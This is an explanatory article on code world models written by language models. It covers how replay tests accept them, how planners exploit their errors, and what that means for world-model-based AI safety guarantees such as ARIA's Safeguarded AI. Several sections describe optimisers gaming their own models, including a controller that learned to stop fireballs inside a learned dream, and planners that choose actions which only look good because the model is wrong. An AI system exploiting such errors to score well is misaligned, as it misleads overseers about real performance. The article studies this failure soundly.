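# Testing machine-written world models before planners use them

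## Code world models and the test they usually pass

A world model is a computer model of how an environment responds to actions. Given a situation and an action, it returns the situation that comes next. A chess engine contains one for chess, and a flight simulator contains one for an aircraft. A machine can use such a model to try out actions and compare where they lead before acting for real. Engineers have long written world models by hand or trained neural networks to imitate the environment. Since about 2024, they have also had large language models write them as ordinary computer programs, working from a description of the environment and some recorded examples of its behaviour.

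Researchers call such a program a code world model. It predicts the next state, legal actions and rewards of a true environment, and whether that environment has reached its end. The environment may be a game, a physical system or a task. A planner is a search algorithm that chooses actions by simulating their consequences, which it does here by running the program many times. The planner has no access to the true environment while it searches, so a mistake in the program can become a mistake in the plan. A code world model must therefore pass an acceptance test, which several papers call a gate, before a planner may use it. In the systems that established the approach, the program must reproduce a set of recorded steps from the true environment. The share of steps it gets right is its transition accuracy, though it is much harder to say what a perfect score is worth than to describe the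 test.

### Why write the model as code

A language model can also serve as the world model itself. One describes the state, names an action and asks what happens next. In the code approach the language model is instead the author of the world model, a distinction that Li, Wang and colleagues draw in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of the field. (The name is slightly unlucky. "Code World Model" is also the name of a neural network that predicts what a program will output, which is a different thing.)

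The main attraction of code world models is speed. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) reports that code makes predictions four to six orders of magnitude faster than a language model does. That difference is decisive when a planner needs thousands of predictions to make one decision. Code is also exact, and a person can read it.

*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason. A language model that picks moves directly tends to play illegal ones and to look only a little way ahead. If it instead writes down the rules as a program, a well-understood search algorithm can look ahead, and play improves with more computing time, provided the program is correct.

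### What the program has to contain

For a single agent, one function can be enough. Dainese and colleagues ask for a `step` function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, the reward and a signal for whether the episode is over. Games with several players need a few more parts. Take a toy game in which two players alternately remove one, two or three counters from a pile of nine, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A code world model for it could look like this:

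```python
INITIAL_STATE = {"pile": 9, "player": 0}

def legal_actions(state):
    return [n for n in (1, 2, 3) if n <= state["pile"]]

def apply_action(state, n):
    return {"pile": state["pile"] - n, "player": 1 - state["player"]}

def is_over(state):
    return state["pile"] == 0

def payoffs(state):
    if not is_over(state):
        return [0, 0]
    winner = 1 - state["player"]      # the player who has just moved
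    return [1, -1] if winner == 0 else [-1, 1]
```

The interface that Lehrach and colleagues use differs only in detail. It follows OpenSpiel, a library of game implementations, and signals the end of a game by returning −4 as the number of the player to move. It represents dice rolls and card shuffles as moves by an extra player called chance, so every function stays deterministic. The experimenters supply the initial state.

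Card games need two more functions because the players do not know the full state. An observation function returns what each player can see. An inference function takes one player's observations and actions so far and produces a complete history of the game, including the hidden deals, that could have led to them. Running that history through the model yields a possible hidden state from which the planner can start.

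### Two ways to plan with it

Monte Carlo tree search is the usual planner for games. It runs many simulations from the current state, building a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation walks down the tree, choosing at every state *s* the action *a* with the highest value of Q(s, a) + c·√(ln N(s) / N(s, a)), where Q is the action's average result so far, N counts visits, and c is a constant. The first term favours actions that have done well, and the second favours actions that few simulations have tried. When the algorithm reaches a state outside the tree, it adds that state, estimates its value by playing random moves from there to the end of the game, and updates Q and N along the path. After the last simulation, it plays the action that did best. Lehrach and colleagues run 1,000 simulations before every move, with ten random play-outs for each new state unless a scoring function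 replaces them. One move can therefore depend on up to 10,000 simulated endings, all produced by the code world model. For card games they use a variant that starts each simulation from a sampled hidden state and pools the statistics of situations the player cannot tell apart.

Model-predictive control does the same job where actions are continuous quantities, such as the torque of a motor, and so can't all be listed. The planner proposes many sequences of actions over a short horizon, runs each through the model, adds up the predicted rewards and keeps the best sequence. It carries out only the first action, observes the result in the true environment, and plans again from there. Starting each plan from a real observation limits the effect of small model errors, but it doesn't help when an error makes the same bad action look good each time.

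### How the program comes about

Two systems introduced the approach independently in 2024. In WorldCoder, by Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis, an agent gathers experience in small grid worlds, and a language model revises its program as the experience comes in. The system keeps a set of candidate programs and picks the next one to revise at random, with odds that favour those passing more tests. GIF-MCTS, by Dainese and colleagues, uses recordings made beforehand in 18 standard control environments, most of them with five random play-throughs and five better ones. Its name stands for "generate, improve and fix with Monte Carlo tree search". It searches a tree of programs in which each branch is a request to the language model to write new lines, correct a wrong prediction or repair a crash.

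Dainese and colleagues count a program as correct if it reproduces every recorded step. Otherwise they give partial credit, with a third of a point at each step for predicting the next state, a third for the reward and a third for the end-of-episode signal. This scoring is lenient. On episodes of 200 steps, a program that never ended an episode but predicted everything else perfectly would score 99.8 per cent, because it would lose only a third of a point per episode.

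Lehrach and colleagues extended the method to two-player games, including games with chance and hidden cards. Their work is the clearest example of the whole pipeline. The agent first plays five complete games with random legal moves and records the states, observations, legal actions and rewards at each step. In the main experiments, the recordings of card games also include the hidden cards, which the agent never sees when it later plays.

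The language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then receives the rules in plain English, the list of functions to write, and a few tests. A script makes these tests from the recordings, step by step. Suppose that in one recorded play-through of the counter game, player 1 took the last three counters in one move. The test sets the state to a pile of three with player 1 to move, checks that taking three is legal, applies the action, and compares the outcome with the record: an empty pile, game over, −1 for player 0 and +1 for player 1. Each test passes or fails, and a crash counts as a failure.

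When tests fail, the system sends the error messages back to the language model and asks for a better version. Lehrach and colleagues tried this both as one long conversation and as a tree of versions, as WorldCoder does. They preferred the tree because the system can return to an earlier version when a series of repairs doesn't help. The loop ends when transition accuracy on the recordings reaches 1.0, or after 500 attempts.

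### Ten games

They applied this to ten games, four of them newly invented, so those four could not have been in any language model's training data. The table gives the finished programs' transition accuracy on the recordings used to repair them and on fresh data, along with the average number of language model calls.

| Game | Hidden information | Accuracy on repair data | Accuracy on fresh data | Calls |
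|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | no | 100% | 100% | 2.0 |
| Connect four | no | 100% | 100% | 2.0 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe | no | 100% | 100% | 2.4 |
| Generalised chess | no | 100% | 100% | 5.2 |
| Backgammon | no | 100% | 99.93% | 16.8 |
| Quadranto | yes | 100% | 100% | 6.0 |
| Leduc poker | yes | 100% | 99.77% | 4.4 |
| Bargaining | yes | 100% | 98.27% | 23.0 |
| Hand of war | yes | 100% | 98.14% | 144.0 |
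| Gin rummy | yes | 78.16% | 74.55% | 500.0 |

Gin rummy is the clear failure. Its scoring has several stages (knocking, laying off cards, counting what is left, and checking for an undercut), and the language model never got them all right within the budget.

In play, the planner with its code world model beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly in nine of the ten games, all except Hand of war. Forfeits complicate this headline result. A player forfeits by attempting an illegal move, and Gemini forfeited all 200 games of backgammon, 189 of the 200 games of generalised chess and nearly every game of gin rummy. Those forfeits show that a language model on its own struggles to play legally, but they are little evidence of how good the programs are. The gin rummy program was so poor that its planner lost on average even to random play. Connect four is better evidence, because the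 planner won all 200 games and only three of those wins were by forfeit.

The same planner running on the real game code is a more telling opponent, since any steady gap between the two must come from the machine-written program. In connect four, both kinds of tic-tac-toe and generalised chess, there is no sign that the program was a handicap. In backgammon, the planner with the code world model won 8 games and lost 92 when it moved first, and won 7 and lost 93 when it moved second, although Lehrach and colleagues report no handicap in any of the five games without hidden information. It lost this heavily even though the program had reproduced every recorded step and 99.93 per cent of the fresh ones. They offer no explanation. The program may produce dice rolls with the wrong frequencies, which a test made from recorded rolls would miss because it checks only what follows each roll. A rare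 error in the program's rules would also fit the figures.

Hand of war provides similar but less clear evidence. Its program also scored 100 per cent on the recordings, yet the planner lost 118 games to Gemini, 50 of them by forfeit. The inference function may have caused some of these forfeits, as it was right on only 94 per cent of new cases.

### Repair data and held-out data

A test oracle is whatever software testers use to determine the correct output. Here the oracle is the recording, which is reliable because the true game produced it. But it covers only the recorded steps, so a program can do anything in other states without failing the test.

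Passing a test is weaker evidence when its recordings are the ones that drove the repairs, because the loop keeps changing the program until it passes those particular tests. In the extreme, a program that stored the recorded steps in a table and looked them up would score 1.0 without containing any rules. A held-out test uses data that played no part in writing or repairing the model. Lehrach and colleagues ran one after synthesis, on 10,000 steps drawn from 100 new games in which each player was either random or a planner with the real rules. The "fresh data" column shows the results of that test.

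The drop between the two columns is small for most games. The drop for Bargaining may come from its rules text, much of which is general advice on haggling (stay polite, be prepared to walk away), so the specifics had to come from five recorded games. The drop is far larger when the recordings leave out the hidden cards. The tests can then check only whether the inference function produces histories that match what a player saw. For Bargaining, the function passed all of these tests on the repair data and 67 per cent of them on held-out data.

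But the stop rule did not use the held-out score. The loop accepted the Hand of war program at 100 per cent, and nothing in the pipeline would have rejected it at 98. For card games, Lehrach and colleagues added one more filter. They produced five programs per game, had planners built on them play each other, and discarded any program that did clearly worse than the best. They had no access to the real rules at that stage, so they used one of the five programs to host the matches. This filter removes programs that crash or behave differently from the others. It cannot expose a mistake that all five share, and shared mistakes are likely when the same language model wrote all five from the same rules text.

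A held-out test estimates how often the program errs on the kind of play that produced the data. If that play seldom triggers a rule, the rule may be absent from both sets of recordings, and the test would then miss any error in how the program handles it.

### Guarantees that rest on a world model

A wrong program in a board game leads to some lost games, but more is at stake in proposals for making AI safe by design, which derive their guarantees from a world model. The best-known proposal, set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), has three components: a mathematical world model, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that either proves that an AI system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it does. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing the AI system directly can find failures but can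 never show that none remain.

They define the guarantee as holding "with respect to the world model". If the model lacks the rule that makes an action harmful, the verifier can certify a system that takes that action, and the proof will still be valid. They list programs written by language models as one way to obtain a world model. They find this method attractive because it scales and people can read the resulting programs, but they name predictive accuracy as a main challenge.

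The largest public effort in this direction is the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme run by ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In November 2025 the agency dropped its plan to train specialised AI systems for the work because general models were improving faster than expected, as the programme's then director explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The present director, Nora Ammann, rewrote the programme's thesis in May 2026. The programme now focuses on tools that AI agents can use to produce formally verified software, with cybersecurity as the first application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects in this area, which share £22 million. The programme still aims to work on power grids, supply chains and clinical trials later.

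The dependence on the model remains despite the change. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people must audit those. The thesis also calls for monitors that compare incoming observations with the model while the system runs.

Recent evidence suggests that the audit will be hard work. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) had five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, write world models for nine small games from a description alone, with reasoning switched off. Of 135 results, 134 ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 matched the reference model exactly. The faulty world models usually contained things the language model had invented. In one game, Claude Opus 5 added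 bid levels that the description had ruled out, and its model had 101 states. The comparison is strict because it also counts reasonable differences in how finely a model divides up the states as mismatches, and Djaffal and colleagues did not measure how the differences affect a planner. Still, checking only that the program ran and was consistent passed nearly every result, including one that modelled a different game from the one described.

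Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. They are replying to the objection that no model of the world is ever complete, so demanding a correct one is hopeless. Their reply seems right, but it leaves the assumptions unchecked. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) adds that a formal specification of the world is itself a model, so formalising can narrow the gap to reality but can't certify that the gap has closed. The paper allows an exception where people have explicitly bounded both what they want and the world in question. A game with written rules fits this exception, so games are a fair place to find out how good the tests can get.

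Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how much model error a safety guarantee can tolerate. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over *n* steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At an error rate of 2 per cent, about that of the Hand of war program on fresh data, this lower bound is 36 per cent after 50 steps; at 0.1 per cent, it is 95 per cent. In this formula, ε is the error rate on the steps that the certified policy will take, whereas a held-out test measures the error rate on steps that other players took. The two rates can differ because the planner chooses actions by their score in the model, and the model's mistakes affect that score.

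## Why planners find the errors in a model

When an error in a world model makes an action look better than it is, the planner becomes more likely to choose that action. Researchers call it model exploitation when a planner chooses actions that look good only because the model is wrong about them. This can happen even if the planner isn't designed to look for errors, because taking the highest score from a long list of imperfect estimates is enough to cause it.

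### Many small errors

Suppose a planner compares K equally good plans, and the model's estimate of each plan's value is off by an independent random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the planner picks the highest one, which is likely to be an overestimate. On average it exceeds the true value by 1.5 standard deviations when K is 10, by 2.5 when K is 100 and by 3.2 when K is 1,000. The same effect occurs in auctions, where the bidder who overestimates the prize the most tends to win it. Economists call this the winner's curse.

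In this example the inflated estimate does no harm, since every alternative was just as good. But if one plan is truly better than the rest by one standard deviation of the error, a planner comparing 10 plans picks it about 34 per cent of the time. A planner comparing 1,000 picks it less than 2 per cent of the time, because at least one of the 999 worse plans nearly always has an error large enough to make it look better. Searching more plans never hurts when the model is correct, but here it mostly adds worse plans that the model might overrate.

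Many real plans share their opening moves and therefore their errors, so a thousand plans may amount to far fewer independent draws. On the other hand, running more simulations averages out random variation but not the error from a wrong rule, which is the same every time.

### One rare bug

Neural networks typically make small errors everywhere, while a program is more often exactly right in most states and badly wrong in a few. If a random play-through reaches a bug with probability 0.001, then at least one of *n* independent play-throughs reaches it with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

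*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) uses typical settings: an acceptance test of about 40 random games and a planner that runs 200 to 600 simulations before each move. Forty random games have a 4 per cent chance of reaching the bug, while 600 random simulations for a single move have a 45 per cent chance. Over ten moves, that rises to 99.8 per cent if the chance per move stays the same. The gap is wider in the ten-game experiment by Lehrach and colleagues, where five recorded games would contain such a bug about once in 200 attempts, but 10,000 simulated endings would almost certainly include it before the first move.

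The planner explores the program far more thoroughly than the test does. But it has no recorded outcomes to compare the program's results with, so it uses wrong results as if they were right.

These figures assume random simulations, so they understate the problem when the bug leads to a high reward. Monte Carlo tree search tends to revisit actions with a high average result. States near a rare bug have had few visits, so one false reward can raise their average sharply. If a state has two visits with an average of 0 and the third returns 1, its average rises to 0.33. Later simulations that come near tend to visit that state, and some of them reach the false reward again. The average rises further, and the increase spreads up the tree to the move the planner is about to make.

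### Agents that cheated their own models

The classic demonstration uses a video game in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) recorded 10,000 random play-throughs and trained a neural network to predict the next picture, in compressed form, and whether the player dies. They then used an evolutionary search to train a small controller entirely inside the network's predictions, which they called a dream. The search favoured the controllers that survived longest in the dream.

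In some play-throughs inside the model, one controller moved in a way that kept the monsters from ever firing. When a fireball began to form, the right movement made it vanish, which doesn't work in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber controlled the dream's randomness with a setting called temperature. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each controller in the real game, where random moves score 210 on average.

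| Temperature | Average score in the dream | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller scored 2,086 in the dream, almost the maximum, but only 193 in reality, slightly less than random play. Cheating explains only part of the gap. At that setting, the monsters in the dream also don't fire whatever the player does, so a controller can score highly without learning to dodge. At a temperature of 1.15, the dream was harder than the real game, with fireballs that moved less predictably. Tricks that relied on an exact response from the model stopped working reliably, and the controller did better in reality than in training. Individual scores varied a great deal (the standard deviation for the controller trained at 1.15 was 556), but the drop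 at the lowest temperature is far too large to be chance.

*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) offers the general explanation that planning is in effect an adversarial attack on the agent's own model. In an adversarial attack, someone changes the input to a neural network until it gives the output they want. A planner does much the same computation when it changes a sequence of actions until the model predicts a high reward.

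In one experiment, researchers trained a network on records of conventional controllers running a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. They then had a planner use the network to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles an hour. The planner proposed abrupt valve movements. When these were applied to the reactor, the results were far from the network's predictions, and the pressure exceeded its limit of 300 kilopascals.

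If planning is an attack on the model, a more powerful optimiser should do more damage. Boney and colleagues found this with a simulated running robot called Half-cheetah. They tested two planners on the same three sets of trained networks. A planner that samples action sequences and keeps the best reached an average return of 10,955. A planner that follows the model's gradient, which raises the predicted score much more efficiently, failed completely because its actions drove the simulator into unstable states. They then added a penalty for action sequences unlike those in the training data. With it, the gradient planner reached 12,796 and the sampling planner 12,967. The networks could already support good plans, but unrestricted search had led the planner away from those plans.

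A planner can exploit model errors that don't show up in ordinary prediction. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) trained networks for five simulated control tasks, on data ranging from random movement to expert play. One task is to swing a ball on a string into a cup. When the networks predicted the outcome of given action sequences, the ball bounced off the cup as it should. The error appeared only during planning, when the planner found a sequence that took the ball through the bottom of the cup. On the hardest task, getting a humanoid figure to stand, the planner found actions that left the figure floating in mid-air.

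Lutter and colleagues also compared the reward the planner predicted with the reward it obtained. When the planner used the true simulator as its model, its predictions were rarely too high. With the learned networks they often were, and for the humanoid they were too high at nearly every step. In *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) report the same problem from their work with physical robots that plan by predicting video, where planners exploit inaccuracies in the model and performance becomes inconsistent.

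Better prediction did not reliably improve planning. When Lutter and colleagues trained the networks to predict further ahead, the prediction error kept falling, but beyond a certain point the planner's reward fell too. In the ball-and-cup task, networks that predicted in coarse time steps had about ten times the error of the other networks, but they were the only ones that earned a high reward. The ball's path after a bounce hardly matters for this task, as long as the ball cannot pass through the cup.

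### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

These cases suggest judging a model by whether it puts plans in the right order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns this idea into a definition. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, possibly at random. Let J(π) be the total reward that policy π earns on average in the true environment, counting later rewards for less, and let Ĵ(π) be the total that the model predicts. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

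J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

The counter game, in which taking the last counter wins, shows such a reversal. Suppose the program omits the option of taking three. With five counters left, the right move is to take one, because every reply from four counters loses. In the faulty program, taking one loses and taking two wins, because the opponent can take only one or two of the three remaining counters and the player then takes the rest. In the real game, the opponent takes all three and wins.

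The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning it includes some policy and every policy obtained by a small enough change to its action probabilities. On such a set, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as the environment does, or either the model or the environment gives every policy the same value.

The proof considers small changes to a policy. If some change raises the true value and lowers the predicted one, then a small step in that direction and another in the opposite direction give two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. To avoid this, both values must rise fastest in the same direction at every policy where they change at all. The proof shows that the two rankings must then be identical everywhere. The theorem still holds if one considers only near-optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones. It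 assumes finitely many states and actions, and a model with correct rewards and errors only in the transitions.

The theorem is slightly weaker than the title suggests. It shows that if two rankings differ, they must put at least one pair of policies in opposite orders, and can't differ only in their ties. It doesn't establish how large the reversal is, or whether a planner would ever choose the policies involved. It also doesn't cover finite sets of policies, which include any set whose policies each name one definite action in each state. Planners for board games usually choose among policies of this kind. For some finite sets, no error in the transitions can do harm, and the paper gives a task with three policies that every possible model ranks correctly.

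To measure size, the paper calls a model ε-exploitable if both the true gap and the reversed gap between two policies exceed ε. It then calculates how far ahead one can plan without that happening. Let δ be the model's largest error for any state and action, measured as the largest difference between the true and the predicted probability of any set of next states. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the safe horizon is

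H = ½ · [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

For ε = 1, which is the most that a single step can earn, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. The safe horizon is then 11 steps at δ = 0.01 and 101 steps at δ = 0.0001. (With discounting, a horizon of *h* steps means that each step counts for 1 − 1/*h* times as much as the step before.)

The example that proves this formula tight also shows why a low prediction error doesn't rule out a reversal. A machine earns one point for every step it runs. Button A is safe, while button B has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the machine for good each time it is pressed. The model has the buttons the wrong way round, but none of its predicted probabilities is off by more than one percentage point. Over 100 steps, always pressing A is worth 100 points and always pressing B about 50, and the model reverses the two. Because the small error favours B at every step, a planner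 using the model would keep pressing B, expecting 100 points and getting about half that.

Transition accuracy can also hide a reversal because it is an average, whereas δ is the worst case over all states and actions. For a program with a bug, the two are almost unrelated. If the true outcome is certain and the program returns a different one, then δ = 1, however rare the situation is. The safe horizon then shrinks to 1 + ε, or two steps in the example above, so this guarantee is of little use for code.

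### A bound that counts the planner's queries

Aguilar Martín proves a more useful guarantee for code. The performance lost by planning on the faulty model instead of the true dynamics is at most the probability that the planner queries the faulty region during a game.

Let E be the set of all queries on which the program's answer differs from the truth. Suppose two copies of the same planner play separate games against the same opponent, one planning with the true rules and the other with the program. Both games use the same random numbers for the planners, the opponent and the dice.

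1. Until one of the planners makes a query in E, both receive the same answers. A planner's next step depends only on those answers and the random numbers, so both make the same queries and the same moves. The opponent and the true game then respond in the same way too.
2. If neither planner ever makes a query in E, the two games are identical and end with the same score. By step 1, it cannot happen that one planner enters E during a game and the other does not.
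3. If both enter E, their games may differ from then on. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, so the scores differ by at most 1.
4. Now average over all the random numbers. The games in step 2 contribute nothing to the difference, and each game in step 3 contributes at most 1. The difference in expected score is therefore at most the probability that the planner makes a query in E.

If the search touches the faulty region in 3 per cent of games, the bug can lower the planner's average result by at most 0.03 of a game. For tasks with another reward scale, the limit is 0.03 times the difference between the highest and lowest possible totals. The proof assumes that the opponent uses the same strategy in both cases and that the planner stops after a set number of simulations. A planner that stops when its time runs out might search more in one game than in the other.

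The bound covers every state the planner simulates, including those that never occur in the game. It has to, because a wrong result in an imagined line of play can change the planner's actual move. Covering so many states also means the bound is often weak. Ten moves' worth of simulations reach the bug in the earlier example 99.8 per cent of the time, so its bound is 0.998, which guarantees almost nothing. The actual harm may be small, because a planner can examine a faulty line and reject it. The bound also doesn't show where the faults are. It is most useful when a tester already suspects a particular rule, and can log the planner's queries and count the games in which the search consults that rule.

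### When exploitation stays small

Planners don't always exploit a model's errors. Boney and colleagues saw no exploitation in the task of balancing a pole on a cart, which takes a single control. In four of the five tasks that Lutter and colleagues studied, planning with a learned network earned only slightly less reward than planning with the true simulator.

The most direct evidence comes from *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026), which compared predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, a task where one motor has to swing up a pendulum with two links. The differences were small. Spieler and Behnke suggest this is because the planner looked only a short way ahead and because it replanned after every step, which may correct errors before they add up.

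This is a counterexample, but a narrow one, with one task, three training runs and ten test episodes for each run. The small amount of search probably helped as well. The planner started from five action sequences proposed by a trained policy, improved each of them once and looked 15 steps ahead, which takes 75 model evaluations per decision. Two other planners in the same experiments used 120,000. With only five candidates, the first calculation above gives an expected excess of just 1.2 standard deviations, and sequences close to a trained policy mostly stay where the model has seen data. Spieler and Behnke also suggest that their planner is less likely to query the model in unfamiliar situations. When they increased the planning horizon or the number of improvement steps, performance fell in some environments, and they name an inaccurate model as a possible cause.

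Replanning can also increase exploitation of the model's errors. Boney and colleagues found more exploitation when the planner replanned at every step, because each new search continued from the previous solution and optimised it further against the same model. Replanning also does not free a cart that keeps pushing against a wall missing from its model.

Little of this reassurance applies to games. A planner that runs thousands of simulations, many of them to the end of the game, has a long horizon and a large search.

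### How bugs in code differ

Most of this evidence comes from neural networks, and errors in code behave differently. A network's errors are usually spread out and tend to grow as the situation becomes less like the training data. Its predictions also drift, because each step starts from the slightly wrong result of the one before. A program can predict a thousand steps exactly, then reach the one condition its author got wrong and return a state unrelated to the true one. Its predictions on either side of that condition may be correct, so testing them would not reveal the error.

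For a tester, a world model written as code has some advantages over a neural network. A correct program doesn't accumulate errors from step to step, so a long horizon is not a danger in itself. Code that branches on conditions often has no useful gradient for a planner to follow towards an error, so the search has to reach a bug by chance before it can favour plans that exploit it. A correct repair also removes the error completely, whereas more training usually only makes a network's errors smaller. But the average error over a sample is even less informative for code than for networks, because a single wrong line may cause all of the error.

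The direction of an error also matters. An optimistic error makes an action look better than it is, which leads the planner to take it, and the result in the true environment then contradicts the prediction. If an error is pessimistic, the planner avoids the action and misses whatever it would have gained. Pessimism does harm when it hides the best action, but not when it affects all options alike. The hardest dreams of Ha and Schmidhuber, for example, predicted scores that were too low, and the controllers trained in them still did well in the real game.

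In a two-player game, one bug can make a model both optimistic and pessimistic. The counter program that omits the option of taking three is pessimistic when the planner faces three counters, because the planner's winning move is missing, and optimistic when the opponent faces three, because the opponent's is. The optimistic error shows up as soon as an opponent takes three counters in a real game. The pessimistic error is harder to notice because the planner never considers taking three, so its games contain no record of what happens when it does.

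## Replay tests and planning success in working systems

Several systems built in 2026 measure both how accurately a machine-written program reproduces recorded experience and how well a planner performs when it relies on that program. If replay accuracy predicted planning success, the usual acceptance test would be good enough in practice, even if it could miss some errors in principle.

### An exact program in a small world

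*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) has the simplest comparison. Its test world is a software team with a backlog, technical debt, bugs and shipped work. A language model wrote the transition program from the written rules. A planner tried every sequence of three actions in the program, carried out the best action in the true environment, and repeated this for 12 steps. The score is the work shipped minus the bugs and half the debt.

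| What chose the actions | Score |
|---|---|
| Planner using the program | 7.5 |
| Planner using the true rules | 7.5 |
| Rule of thumb, without a model | 5.0 |
| Random choice | 3.8 |
| Planner using a language model's own predictions | 0.0 |

The two scores of 7.5 had to match because the program was exact, so we can't infer anything from the match about a program that is nearly right.

The score of zero is harder to interpret. The language model made predictions so slowly (86 seconds per episode) that the planner looked only two actions ahead. The system also treated an action as having no effect when it could not parse the model's reply as a state. The score therefore reflects both false predictions and unreadable replies, in unknown proportions. Schwoebel and colleagues argue that planning through an unverified model was worse than not planning, whichever caused the failures. That is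 true of this run, but if the cause was formatting, the score is weak evidence of the harm that wrong predictions do.

In another experiment, Schwoebel and colleagues trained several models on 10,000 recorded steps from two such worlds and planned with each. Planning with the exact program scored 7.5. Two of the models got 75 and 70 per cent of test steps exactly right within the range of the training data, but planning with them scored 5.6 and −2.6. A lookup method, which returns the outcome of the most similar recorded step, got all of those test steps right but scored only 5.7. It also failed every test on states ten times larger than the recorded ones. The researchers attribute the poor planning scores to lookahead, which takes the agent into states that were not in the training data.

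Programs written from recordings alone can have the same weakness. Without the rules text, a 30-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs that reproduced about 90 per cent of the steps it had seen but were right on only 33 per cent of probes designed to exercise each branch of the rules.

"Verified" here means only that the program parses, runs without crashing and respects some declared invariants, such as a quantity never going negative. When a weaker language model wrote the programs, they all passed this check, but none was right on every branch. The method applies only to domains whose states and rules someone can write down completely. Even there, the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model that wrote most of the programs fell from 100 per cent with four interacting rules to 53 per cent with eight and 15 per cent with sixteen. Much stronger models now exist and may do better,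 but the experiment doesn't show where their limit lies.

### Replay during play: ARC-AGI-3

In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract turn-based games, the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, and every action counts towards the score. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) described an agent that writes a program for each game, checks it against its own past moves, simplifies it and plans with it. The agent worked, but it was unclear which of these steps helped.

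A follow-up by Rodionov (2026), *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compares four variants on the 25 public games (183 levels). The textual variant must keep a written description of the game. The executable variant must also maintain a simulator and planning code. The simplification variant adds regular prompts to replace special cases with general rules, and the verification variant adds a replay test. All four use the same coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, and can run Python at any time, so even the textual variant can write a throwaway script.

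The replay test covers every recorded attempt from the first level to the current one. It reconstructs the starting state, feeds the recorded actions into the program and compares the program's output with the record at each step. The predicted status (running, level completed or game over) must match the record. While the level is running, the program must also reproduce all 64 × 64 cells of the picture exactly, once any animation has finished. A second test runs the agent's planner on completed levels, and the plan must succeed inside the program.

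This test is stricter than the one Lehrach and colleagues used, and its recordings come from the agent's own play. If the agent acts on a wrong prediction, the true result is recorded and becomes a test case. But actions the planner considered and rejected still leave no record.

The table gives the average score for each combination of language model and reasoning effort, with the number of unfinished levels in brackets. A score of 100 means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

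| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4, high | 34.16 (85) | 33.54 (92) | 30.60 (88) | 39.16 (78) |
| gpt-5.4, xhigh | 40.67 (71) | 44.72 (73) | 53.10 (59) | 53.72 (45) |
| gpt-5.5, high | 58.85 (36) | 51.16 (53) | 58.35 (34) | 65.64 (22) |
| gpt-5.5, xhigh | 72.51 (17) | 69.70 (17) | 73.09 (14) | 74.78 (12) |

Verification scored highest in all four settings. If the variants were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 256. The size of the benefit is much less certain, because each variant played each game only once per setting. With gpt-5.5 at high effort, verification beat simplification by an average of 7.29 points, with a standard error of about 5.8 points across games. On one game, the verification variant scored 85.93 at high effort but only 4.76 at xhigh effort, which Rodionov describes as tunnel vision in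 a single run.

A simulator without a replay test gave no clear advantage. With gpt-5.5, the executable variant did worse than the textual one at both effort levels. Rodionov suggests that maintaining the simulator took effort away from solving the game. Plans based on a wrong simulator could also explain the result, and the experiment can't separate the two.

Verification helped, but the verification variant's token use, weighted by token prices, was 1.8 to 3.3 times that of the textual variant and 1.2 to 1.5 times that of the simplification variant. Using a better language model or more reasoning effort often raised the score more than switching variants did.

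The result can't be credited to the replay test alone, because the verification variant also received a fixed structure for its program, templates and diagnostic tools, any of which could have helped. Rodionov did not test verification without simplification. The agent was told to run the replay test after each change, but nothing enforced this. Its workspace also contained a tool that aborts a plan on the first wrong prediction, which the agent was not told about but could discover. The study does not report how accurate the finished programs were, so it shows the value of a package of checks during play, but not whether more accurate programs lead to better plans.

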